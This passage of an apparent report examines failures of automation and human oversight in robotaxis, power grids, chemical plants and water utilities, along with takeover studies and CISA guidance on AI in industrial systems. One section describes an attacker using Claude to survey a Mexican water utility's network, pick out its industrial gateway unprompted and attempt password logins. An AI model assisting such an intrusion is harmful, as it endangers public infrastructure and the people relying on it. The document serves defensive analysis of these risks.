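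By the morning after the dragging, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about it, according to Luu's notes on an inquiry by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired. Cruise planned to inform officials by playing them the full video, and did not volunteer that the dragging had happened. Regulators revoked its permit and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report barely covers the dealings between the two. The inquiry also did not cover the general safety of Cruise's cars. Exponent's technical findings are easier to trust, since they are unfavourable to the company that paid for the inquiry.

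### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the city. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

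The arrangement worked for several hours. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Responses then slowed, and cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sent the cars to depots or to the side of the road. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

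The rule made each car more cautious, but it also made the fleet fragile because all the cars depended on the same group of human assistants. Suppose the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. Waits are short when 30 requests arrive each minute, but when 50 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another seven and a half minutes for an answer. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this problem.

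The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. On the day of the outage, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. Even if all 70 assistants had been on duty and had ignored every other city, each would have been responsible for about 12 of those cars. Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, noted from pictures of the scene that some robotaxis were also blocking one another. An assistant who handles cars one by one may tell a car to go when another car has to move first.

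The city's fallback was a Waymo telephone line for police, firefighters and dispatchers, which also became overloaded. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on it, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. A city bus or tram lost 41 minutes. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive himself at 5:46 p.m. to say that a car was blocking a fire engine, and she confirmed at 8:24 p.m. that all reported locations were clear, according to messages published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

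The size of the failure depends on what one counts. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports how many cars had to be retrieved manually.

| What happened on 20 December | Number | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the outage area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Manual retrievals | At least 63 | SFCTA |
| Separate incidents reported to the city, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42, against 6 a week earlier | SFMTA |
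| Dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline | 31, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total | SFMTA |
| Cars that emergency crews moved | 2 | Waymo |
| Incidents in which emergency crews moved cars | At least 4 | SFMTA |

The SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area. It probably confused stops with cars. Waymo says the car drove on by itself after over 96 percent of the stops, and that some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion. If every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been at most about 23 stops per 100 signals crossed. The true rate is lower, but Waymo's figures don't show by how much.

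Most of the incident reports reached the city between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension did not clear the streets, because cars already stuck still needed help and the others had to drive through the same dark intersections to leave. Waymo told the hearing that it had not suspended service earlier because it wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

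Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and blamed how Waymo managed its operations. This seems a fair account of the evening, though it takes the confirmation rule for granted. Waymo concluded that the rule dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of the fleet.

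Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in queries about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer queries. The company told the hearing that it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems. Sending fewer queries shortens the queues, but it leaves cars to make more decisions unchecked during a blackout, when street conditions are especially unusual. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, instead called in the Cyprus Mail for backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. Spare staff would have to be paid every day, whereas the software change costs very little, which may explain why it came first.

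### Robotaxi failures in 2026

A person's confirmation, used as a fallback, can also be wrong. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 cases in which its cars had illegally passed school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the violations continued in January. In one of them, a car correctly stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to an assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB found that the assistant wrongly answered "No". In response, the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

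In Wuhan, China, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped simultaneously on the evening of 31 March 2026, according to a police officer cited by The Express Tribune (2026). Some were on expressways, where stopping is a poor fallback. Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions passengers stuck for hours and videos of cars hit from behind by other vehicles. Police and company staff helped the passengers out. Police reported no injuries and initially attributed the stops to a "system failure". Three days later, according to Cheng (2026) in *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*, the cause was still under investigation and Apollo Go had not formally responded. The simultaneous stops suggest that the cars shared something that failed, as identical PLCs share a software bug, but the public record doesn't identify what failed.

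Other cases in 2026 had more ordinary causes. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In July, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A car with an empty battery can't pull over, however good its software is. A fleet manager could prevent this by calling cars back while they still have enough charge to get through a traffic jam.

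Heavy rain partly tested whether Waymo now acts earlier. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down. This was far better than the night of the power cut, but the storm, unlike a substation fire, could be forecast.

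### Electricity forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

The Covid-19 lockdowns were an unplanned test of how grid companies' demand forecasting models handle distribution shift. These models rely heavily on the weather, the calendar and recent electricity consumption. In spring 2020 the weather and the calendar were normal, but offices, shops and factories had closed. In April the International Energy Agency estimated that full lockdowns had cut electricity demand by a fifth or more in several countries, and weekday demand began to resemble Sunday demand.

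A model trained on normal weekday demand would forecast too much demand during a lockdown. If demand falls by 15 percent and the model doesn't adjust, its forecast is about 18 percent too high, while a good day-ahead model might normally be wrong by about 2 percent. Retraining would hardly help at first, because two weeks of lockdown make up less than 2 percent of the days in a two-year archive, and a model that gives every day equal weight will keep predicting the old pattern.

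Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude later studied the French lockdown and found that conventional models performed badly from the start. They reduced the errors significantly with models that kept adjusting to the latest observations. They also used data from Italy, where the lockdown had started earlier, to anticipate the change in France. Using data from another place this way works only if the same disruption has already happened there.

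A model that quickly learns the lockdown pattern will forecast too little demand when the shops reopen, much as Rimawi's sorting robot had trouble when the light came back on. The lockdowns also tested only forecasts that were too high. Such forecasts leave a grid with surplus generation, which is costly and can make voltage hard to control, but an equally large error in the other direction could leave it short of power. Operators could also correct the forecasts during the day, so the size of a model's error does not measure how well the grid coped.

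### A learned controller in a chemical plant

In early 2022, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a controller trained by reinforcement learning run part of a distillation process for 35 days without human intervention. The controller set valves that operators had adjusted by hand because PID control could not handle the process. The plant's later owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently, which Yokogawa announced in 2023 after about a year of use.

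The companies trained the controller on a simulator, and experts compared its choices with past operating data before it controlled any real valves. It controlled only one part of one plant and operated inside a conventional control system, which continued to run the rest.

Yokogawa reported stable product quality through the seasons and about 40 percent less steam use than under manual control. These figures come from the supplier, and the plant's owner had helped to develop the project. No independent measurements seem to be public. A year of operation is much stronger evidence than simulator results, but it shows only how the controller performed while it worked. The company has not published what happened when a sensor failed, how often operators took over or how well they could still run the column by hand, all of which would matter more for resilience than the steam savings.

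### Attackers who use AI

The clearest documented case of attackers using AI against an industrial target is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos, an OT security company, describes the intrusion in *AI in the Breach*, based on more than 350 files that another security firm, Gambit Security, had recovered. Most were malicious scripts that the attacker had produced with Anthropic's Claude. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT models, mainly to process stolen data.

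The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Claude to survey it. Claude singled out a server connecting the office computers to the industrial side, although the attacker had not asked it to look for operational technology (OT). Claude then compiled a list of likely passwords from the manufacturer's documentation and information about the utility, and tried them in an automated login attempt. None of the passwords worked. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the OT environment.

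According to Dragos, the techniques were familiar, but the AI cut work that would normally take days or weeks to hours. It wrote and repeatedly improved a 17,000-line script, and supplied industrial knowledge that the attacker did not appear to have. Utilities that relied on intruders not recognising their control systems have lost some of that protection. The utility in this case had little other protection, because its login page required only a single password.

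Dragos sells tools for monitoring industrial networks, so its advice to monitor them more closely suits its business. Its statement that it has not seen AI give attackers new capabilities specific to industrial systems is more credible because it does not help sell those tools. Other records of the case add little independent support. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from the water sector's security body, summarises Dragos's findings, and the text of OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) is AI-generated. Someone counting database entries could therefore mistake one investigation for three.

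In Monterrey, AI was the attacker's tool, not the target. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning, fooling or taking over an AI component in a working plant. The experiments on water-treatment data and simulated grids show such attacks are possible, so the lack of cases may mean few plants give AI enough control to make it worth attacking. It may also mean operators mistake such attacks for sensor faults and don't investigate further.

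### What the records leave out

Most of these cases lack the data needed to calculate a failure rate. For the 19 illegal passes in Texas, a rate would require the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars met, which is not in the public reports. The comparison with human drivers is also uncertain. In the Austin case, six vehicles passed the same bus, and only one was the robotaxi. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, mentions more than 100 problems that San Francisco's bus drivers recorded with Waymo cars, and about 500,000 paid Waymo trips a week. These two figures can't be combined into a meaningful rate, because the trips are spread over 15 cities and the bus drivers work in one.

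Companies also choose what to publish. At the March hearing, Waymo cited an 88 percent reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers in San Francisco. Even if accurate, a crash rate doesn't include incidents such as an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company refused to give the number of stops during the power cut. Waymo released the figure three weeks later but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential. At the hearing, it still declined to disclose how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many vehicles it has for each remote assistant.

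The city's records are incomplete because dispatchers and bus controllers who are busy with an emergency don't stop to fill in a form about a robotaxi. The SFMTA considers its own count far too low. The count presumably misses the most incidents when staff are busiest.

Accounts of the same incident can disagree even on simple facts. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxis Allegedly Contributed to Traffic Gridlock* reports that city officials ordered the fleet off the road, while Waymo's filing describes the suspension as the company's own decision and mentions no order. The mayor's first messages and the suspension were only minutes apart, so either could be a fair summary. The difference matters for judging whether the company's own monitoring would have stopped the fleet without contact from the city.

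San Francisco has asked for the number, duration and location of such stops. With the start and end times of each stop, an analyst could plot how many cars were stuck in each minute of that evening, and see whether the recovery began when the service stopped at 5:55 p.m. or only when traffic thinned later. Waymo has reported details of its stops to the state regulator, but in confidence, so the city can't make this plot.

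## Studies of the people who must take over

Many of the fallbacks described so far rely on a person, such as an operator who corrects a bad forecast or a remote assistant who tells a driverless car whether it may go. That person is part of the system and can fail too. Operators may learn of a problem too late, know too little about what led to it, or face so many alarms that they miss the important one. They may also be out of practice because the automation has done the job for years.

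### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of the problem, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, but can automate only the tasks they fully understand and leave the rest to operators. Operators usually have to watch the automation and take over when it fails, which tends to happen when the process is behaving strangely. They therefore need more skill than average when they take over, even though they have had less practice.

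Manual skill fades first in the fine details of timing and strength. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. If the water tank's level then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a faulty valve or their own corrections.

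Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Swissgrid's operators are like that first generation, because they activated reserves themselves for decades.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over from an AI within a minute starts without that picture.

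Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge concludes from experiments Mackworth published in 1950 that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice if it fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check decisions as fast as a computer makes them, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. With a neural network, they can't trace the reasoning afterwards either.

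A controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If the tank springs a leak, the controller opens the inlet further and the level stays at two metres. The operator may not notice until the valve is fully open and the level drops. Bainbridge therefore wanted automation to watch for unusual movements and to fail obviously. She rejected graceful degradation in computers because a gradual loss of performance is hard to spot. Her objection applies to AI components with a planned fallback, but designers can largely meet it by making the system raise an alarm at each step down in performance.

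She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. A basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so operators also need to practise general strategies. Her final irony is that the most successful automation may require the most training, because operators so rarely have to intervene.

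Bainbridge built this argument from earlier studies and some anecdotes, such as one about a plant where operators switched to manual control at night when no managers were present. The argument explains how a takeover could go wrong, but not how often or how badly.

### Seconds to take the wheel

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in driving simulators. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulated car at 70 miles an hour to take back control when there was no emergency. The fastest responses took about 2 seconds. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, long enough for a car at that speed to travel more than 800 metres. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly and less predictably.

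In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or tablet, and faster when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. This last result supports Bainbridge's point about practice. Experiments with repeated takeovers therefore probably overstate how well drivers would perform on a real road, where the first takeover might come after months of trouble-free driving.

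*Transition to Manual* (2014), a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Most people have their hands on the wheel within ten seconds, but a designer who allowed only that long would rely on drivers who could not yet steer normally. In the Uber crash, even an alert at the first radar detection would have given the operator less than six seconds.

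Simulators are good for comparing conditions, such as reading and not reading, because researchers can repeat the same event safely and time it exactly. The measured times are less certain, because participants know they are being watched and that nobody can get hurt, and a session of an hour or two can't recreate the boredom of a long deployment. Plant operators would probably take longer than drivers, since they often have to work out what has failed before they can choose an action.

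### Wrong advice

People can also fail while paying attention, by trusting the computer too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

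The 59 percent applies only to events that the aid missed, so it doesn't show that people are better off without help. Suppose people with an aid catch 99 percent of the events it flags and 59 percent of those it misses, while people without one catch 97 percent of all events. The two groups perform equally well if the aid's miss rate m satisfies

0.99 × (1 − m) + 0.59 × m = 0.97

which gives m = 0.05. The aid helps as long as it misses fewer than one event in 20. A distribution shift could push an AI past that point without any change in how much its operators trust it.

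Students have little at stake, but a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues found automation bias in professional pilots too. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance made fewer errors from automation bias.

Whether automated help improves performance also depends on workload. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, Ephrath found that computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Bainbridge also quotes Sinaiko's observation that operators left decisions to the computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. If the autopilot result applies more widely, the busy operators were refusing help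 when it would have been most useful.

Explanations are a common proposal for helping people spot wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions when they made checking a suggestion much easier than solving the maze. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. Participants judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

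The difference may be how easily people could check what they were told. An alarm on the water tank might report that the inflow meter shows water coming in, nothing is flowing out and the reported level has not moved. An operator can confirm this in seconds. A chart ranking 40 sensors by their influence on a neural network looks informative but gives the operator little to check. None of these experiments took place in a control room, and trained operators know their plant far better than the participants knew their mazes or test questions. A utility could test explanations on its own training simulator by including some wrong advice and counting how often operators follow it.

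### Forty-eight hours by hand

A plant may also have to do without its usual controls for days. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of industrial security practitioners by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. Only 15 percent of the 696 practitioners said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, without centralised SCADA or distributed control. Another 34 percent considered their plants partially capable, and 40 percent did not know. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) describes the 15 percent as "fully capable".

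The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* within days of the SANS results. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The coalition wants operational resilience to become a central objective of US policy on AI security.

It's not clear how many of the SANS respondents would know the answer. Help Net Security describes them as the people who would run the manual controls, but Infosecurity Magazine calls them IT and security professionals. The four most common roles among the previous year's 330 respondents were all in security, according to *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025). If the 2026 sample was similar, many of the 40 percent may not know what their colleagues in the control room can do. For a random sample of 696, the 15 percent would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but that margin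 doesn't account for any bias from people choosing whether to answer. Claroty, which sells industrial security products, is among the sponsors of SANS (2026).

Security chiefs sounded far more confident. In a smaller sample, all of them expected their plants to keep running if attackers compromised the whole office network. Thirty-eight percent expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62 percent temporarily on manual controls. Both groups could be right, because they were asked different questions. An isolated plant can still have its SCADA system, and "temporarily" may mean less than 48 hours.

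For the same reason, the drop from an earlier SANS figure is less dramatic than it looks. In 2023, 56 percent of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. A plant with such a plan can still be unable to keep producing safely for two days. The 2026 question also concerns a much larger loss than the failure of one AI component. For example, if the tank's AI fails and a PID controller takes over, nobody has to turn a valve by hand.

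The surveys are more informative about practice. In 2025, 33 percent of respondents said their organisations tested or simulated recovery of OT, and 16 percent said they never formally tested their resilience plans. According to leaders surveyed in 2026, IT security staff must attend 83 percent of industrial tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an emergency. Plant managers and frontline staff must attend only 58 percent, although they are the ones who would run the process by hand.

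Among organisations that test at least annually and include industrial systems fully in their recovery planning, 46 percent expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27 percent of all respondents. Testing may explain the difference, or well-funded organisations may both test more and have better equipment. The main text of the 2025 report also states that organisations that rated themselves fully prepared were 66 percent more likely to include field technicians in exercises. A highlighted box in the report says seven times more likely, which is probably a misprint for 1.7 times.

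Staffing may limit manual operation more than skill does. For example, a water utility might have 12 pumping stations that normally run unattended. If each needs one person around the clock in 12-hour shifts, 48 hours of manual operation takes 48 shifts. Fifteen qualified operators working one shift a day can cover only 30. A drill at two or three stations would expose the shortage quickly, whereas people can answer a survey question about manual operation without doing this calculation.

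Many organisations also depend on very few experts. In the 2026 survey, 68 percent said losing one or two key people would delay their response or create severe risk, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that a third are deploying AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages. Doing so may help on ordinary days, but it could also take away the routine work that the experts' successors would have learned from.

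### Approving actions in time

Requiring a person to approve an AI's actions might prevent some failures before anyone has to take over. A separate SANS survey, reported in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), suggests how often the question of approval arises. It found that 37 percent of organisations use or are piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among deployments already in operation, 26 percent can write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents weren't sure about another 26 percent.

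In his survey, Michael Hoffman recommends several checks between the AI and the controller. Software should reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change and flag anything unusual. A person should approve changes related to safety. That person may know something that no sensor reports. For example, an operator who knew that a maintenance crew was inside a tank would refuse to refill it.

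Plant staff need to know which actions can affect equipment before they can decide which ones need approval. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9 percent of survey respondents had formally mapped which actions can do so. Takepoint Research conducted the survey, and the security vendors Nozomi and BlastWave sponsored it along with the publication Industrial Cyber.

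The opposing argument is that people are too slow. In Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*, Martin Riley of the security firm Bridewell argues that attackers can go from first access to data theft in minutes, so defenders must respond in minutes too. The research firm Censuswide surveyed 600 security professionals in British infrastructure organisations for Bridewell and found that 36 percent use AI to automate incident response. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, surveyed more than 1,600 leaders and found that 15 percent contain incidents in minutes through automation and 51 percent want to within a year, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026).

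Both companies would benefit from more automation, and their surveys measure its use and appeal, not how often an automatic response causes damage. Speed is also a weaker argument for automation in a plant than in an office, because wrongly disconnecting a pump's controller may stop the pump, while wrongly disconnecting a laptop inconveniences one employee.

For the physical process, the answer depends mainly on how much time there is. The times below are typical orders of magnitude and vary by plant.

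| Decision | Time before harm | A workable role for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short-circuited power line | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Approve the protection settings in advance |
| Respond to a very fast reactor fault | A few seconds | Approve the automatic response in advance |
| Take over a car that has lost track of the road | Seconds | Take over if ready, while the car prepares its own stop |
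| Close the inlet of a rising tank | Minutes | Decide, with a float switch as backup |
| Restart a process after a safety shutdown | Often hours | Investigate, then approve |
| Move a maintenance date | Days | Approve or change it |

Bainbridge made much the same distinction in 1983. Manual shutdown can work if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures that develop at speeds between these, operators can sometimes gain time with a few well-practised actions.

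The tank from the Simplex example shows how quickly the minutes disappear. Its level can rise by 0.5 metres a minute, and the valve takes two minutes to close. If an alarm sounds at a reading of 7 metres, the true level could be 7.2. With 0.2 minutes between checks and the rim at 10 metres, the operator has

(10 − 7.2) / 0.5 − 2 − 0.2 = 3.4 minutes

to notice the alarm, understand it and close the valve. An operator who needs ten minutes would have to get the alarm at 3.7 metres. The tank is normally fuller than that, so the alarm would sound almost constantly and the operator would learn to ignore it.

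Waiting for approval is also safe only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. An AI can wait until Monday for approval of a new maintenance date, but an overloaded power line keeps heating up while a request is pending. Designers therefore have to decide what the system does if nobody answers. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars blocked streets while they waited for their human assistants.

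Attackers can target the approval too. In the SANS survey on AI, one in five respondents had encountered social engineering that used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) against site staff. Plants often accept approval for changes by phone or radio once someone recognises the caller's voice, so an attacker could use a cloned voice to give it. Calling back on a known number would help but takes time.

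For fast decisions, people can approve limits in advance instead of approving each command. The tank's engineers can choose its switching level and maximum rate of rise when they have time to think, and the software can then enforce both within one cycle. This fits Bainbridge's conclusion that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. It doesn't resolve how to handle an unfamiliar fault that develops over two or three minutes, because no engineer has set a limit for it and the operator may still be diagnosing it when time runs out.

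## Official guidance, standards and law

Engineers who want to set an AI component's limits in advance can use official guidance, technical standards and, in the European Union, a law. Most of these documents record what experts agreed on and contain few measurements. A utility therefore needs to know what evidence supports each document and whether compliance is mandatory.

### Advice from nine agencies

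The fullest official advice on AI in industrial plants is the guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025. The nine agencies come from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. They organise their advice under four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks and how developers build it securely, and train staff.
2. Consider whether AI suits the plant, its data and its suppliers.
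3. Set up governance and testing.
4. Build in oversight and failsafe measures.

Under the first principle, the agencies want staff to be able to check an AI's output by other means, such as a second sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. For example, an operator who hears a pump running dry can tell that a neural network has wrongly classified it as healthy, without understanding how the network works.

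Under the second, owners should ask whether an established tool would already meet their needs. NSA (2025), the US National Security Agency's summary of the guidance, more bluntly advises using AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The agencies also suggest contract terms that require suppliers to disclose the AI features in their products, warn customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch those features off. Disclosure matters when a plant buys an ordinary controller that contains a learned model, because the operator can't plan for the failure of a model they don't know about.

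The agencies recommend testing the AI on separate equipment first, then adding real hardware, and only then moving to the working plant. Once the AI is in use, owners should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and log the components' inputs and outputs. They should also compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of true ones. Doing this before installing the detector would reveal its 14 false alarms a day.

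The agencies offer little evidence for their advice. The reference list has three entries: a blog post about the Purdue model, a slide presentation on functional safety and an online lesson about language-model settings. The other links lead mostly to official guidance and frameworks. The agencies describe no accident or experiment and give no failure rates. They may know of incidents they can't publish, but readers can't check that. Five companies that sell security products (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks) contributed to the document, along with BP and Australian infrastructure organisations.

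Nobody has to follow the guidance. Its disclaimer makes every action voluntary and leaves existing legal duties unchanged.

### A fictional generator

The agencies illustrate the second principle with an invented company that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. The project succeeds if it cuts downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent, and improves overall equipment effectiveness, a combined measure of a machine's productive output, by 10 percent. Data collection must not use more than 80 percent of the network's bandwidth.

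The numbers are specific enough that a product could fail to meet them, but the agencies don't explain how they chose them. False alarms only have to be "rare", and there is no limit on missed failures. The only risk in the example is that staff replace equipment too early. If every failure caused the same downtime, a model that prevented one failure in four would meet the 25 percent target while missing the other three. Those misses could do more harm than before if the company had cut back on inspections because it trusted the model. A company could limit the share of missed failures and keep its old inspection schedule until the model had met that limit for a year or two.

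### Sending data out of the plant

An AI tool that needs a plant's readings doesn't always need a connection into the plant. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes copies of its data to an outside AI system. An intruder who takes over that system then has no standing route back to the controllers. The server targeted in the Monterrey intrusion provided the sort of link this advice is meant to avoid.

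The one-way link suits forecasts, alarms and advice, but it can't support an AI that operates a valve, because commands have to travel inwards. If the outside system recommends a harmful set point, the error can still reach the plant without any intrusion when an operator types it in. The exported data also need protection, because a model trained on pressures and flow rates may retain information about the plant long after the readings would have lost their value.

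The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, but studies of human takeover suggest that a person in the loop may also be too slow.

They are firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They base this on the models' tendency to invent plausible answers. "Safety" here means functional safety, so the warning covers a model that decides whether to trip a reactor but not one that drafts a maintenance report. A model that summarises alarms for an operator is harder to classify, because if the summary omits the important alarm, the model has largely made the operator's decision.

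The agencies also recommend asking for AI outputs that document how the system reached its decision, but in the same document they call it an open question whether explanation tools are adequate for OT. Experiments on explanations have had mixed results, which supports that caution. Until somebody tests such tools in control rooms, a utility has little reason to count an explanation as a safeguard.

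### Returning to non-AI systems

CISA advises owners to set thresholds for returning to conventional systems, such as when the AI's performance falls too low, but gives no values. A utility that uses AI to forecast a town's water demand might return to last week's figures if the error stays above 10 percent for three hours. The utility can measure this error because it learns the true demand within the hour. A threshold for an attack detector is much harder to set, since a real attack may not happen for years and a missed one leaves no error to measure.

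The agencies state that adding AI to a plant "inevitably generates new failure states", and that operators should include these failure states in their safety procedures and incident plans, along with ways to bypass or replace the AI. On the water tank, a simple timer can detect when the AI's server stops or its commands arrive late, and a rule that compares commands with the changing water level can detect when the server sends the same command for hours. To detect commands that look normal but are wrong, the plant needs an independent measurement such as the float switch.

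A written bypass procedure also depends on equipment that still works. If the tank's old PID controller has been idle for three years, its settings may no longer suit the pumps. The utility would have to run the tank on that controller from time to time to find out.

### Zero trust in industrial plants

Zero trust is a security approach in which being inside the network does not automatically give a user or device access. Each has to prove its identity repeatedly, and defenders plan as if an intruder had already broken in. The approach comes from office IT. CISA wrote *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. The agencies call blanket application of zero trust to operational technology (OT) neither reasonable nor feasible.

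Some office security measures can shut down a plant. Scanning a network for devices may knock an old controller offline. Encryption can delay urgent messages, so the agencies emphasize digital signatures over encryption, since signatures prove who sent a message without hiding its contents. An operator locked out during an emergency can't close a valve, so the plant needs emergency accounts that bypass the usual access controls and leave a record of their use.

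The guide doesn't discuss AI, but several of its measures would limit what a faulty AI component can do. For example, engineers can set read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC, so an AI tool could read a tank's level but not change a valve's set point. The agencies also recommend separating control systems from safety systems and making each part of the network self-sufficient, so that a plant cut off from a cloud-based model could still run.

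Under their advice on isolation, the right response depends on what the intruder has reached. If an intruder gets into the safety network, shutting down may limit the harm to lost production. If the intruder is on a disconnected engineering workstation, the owner may choose to keep running. A utility would need to decide before an attack whether to shut down or keep running if an intruder reaches its AI server, ideally with its process engineers involved.

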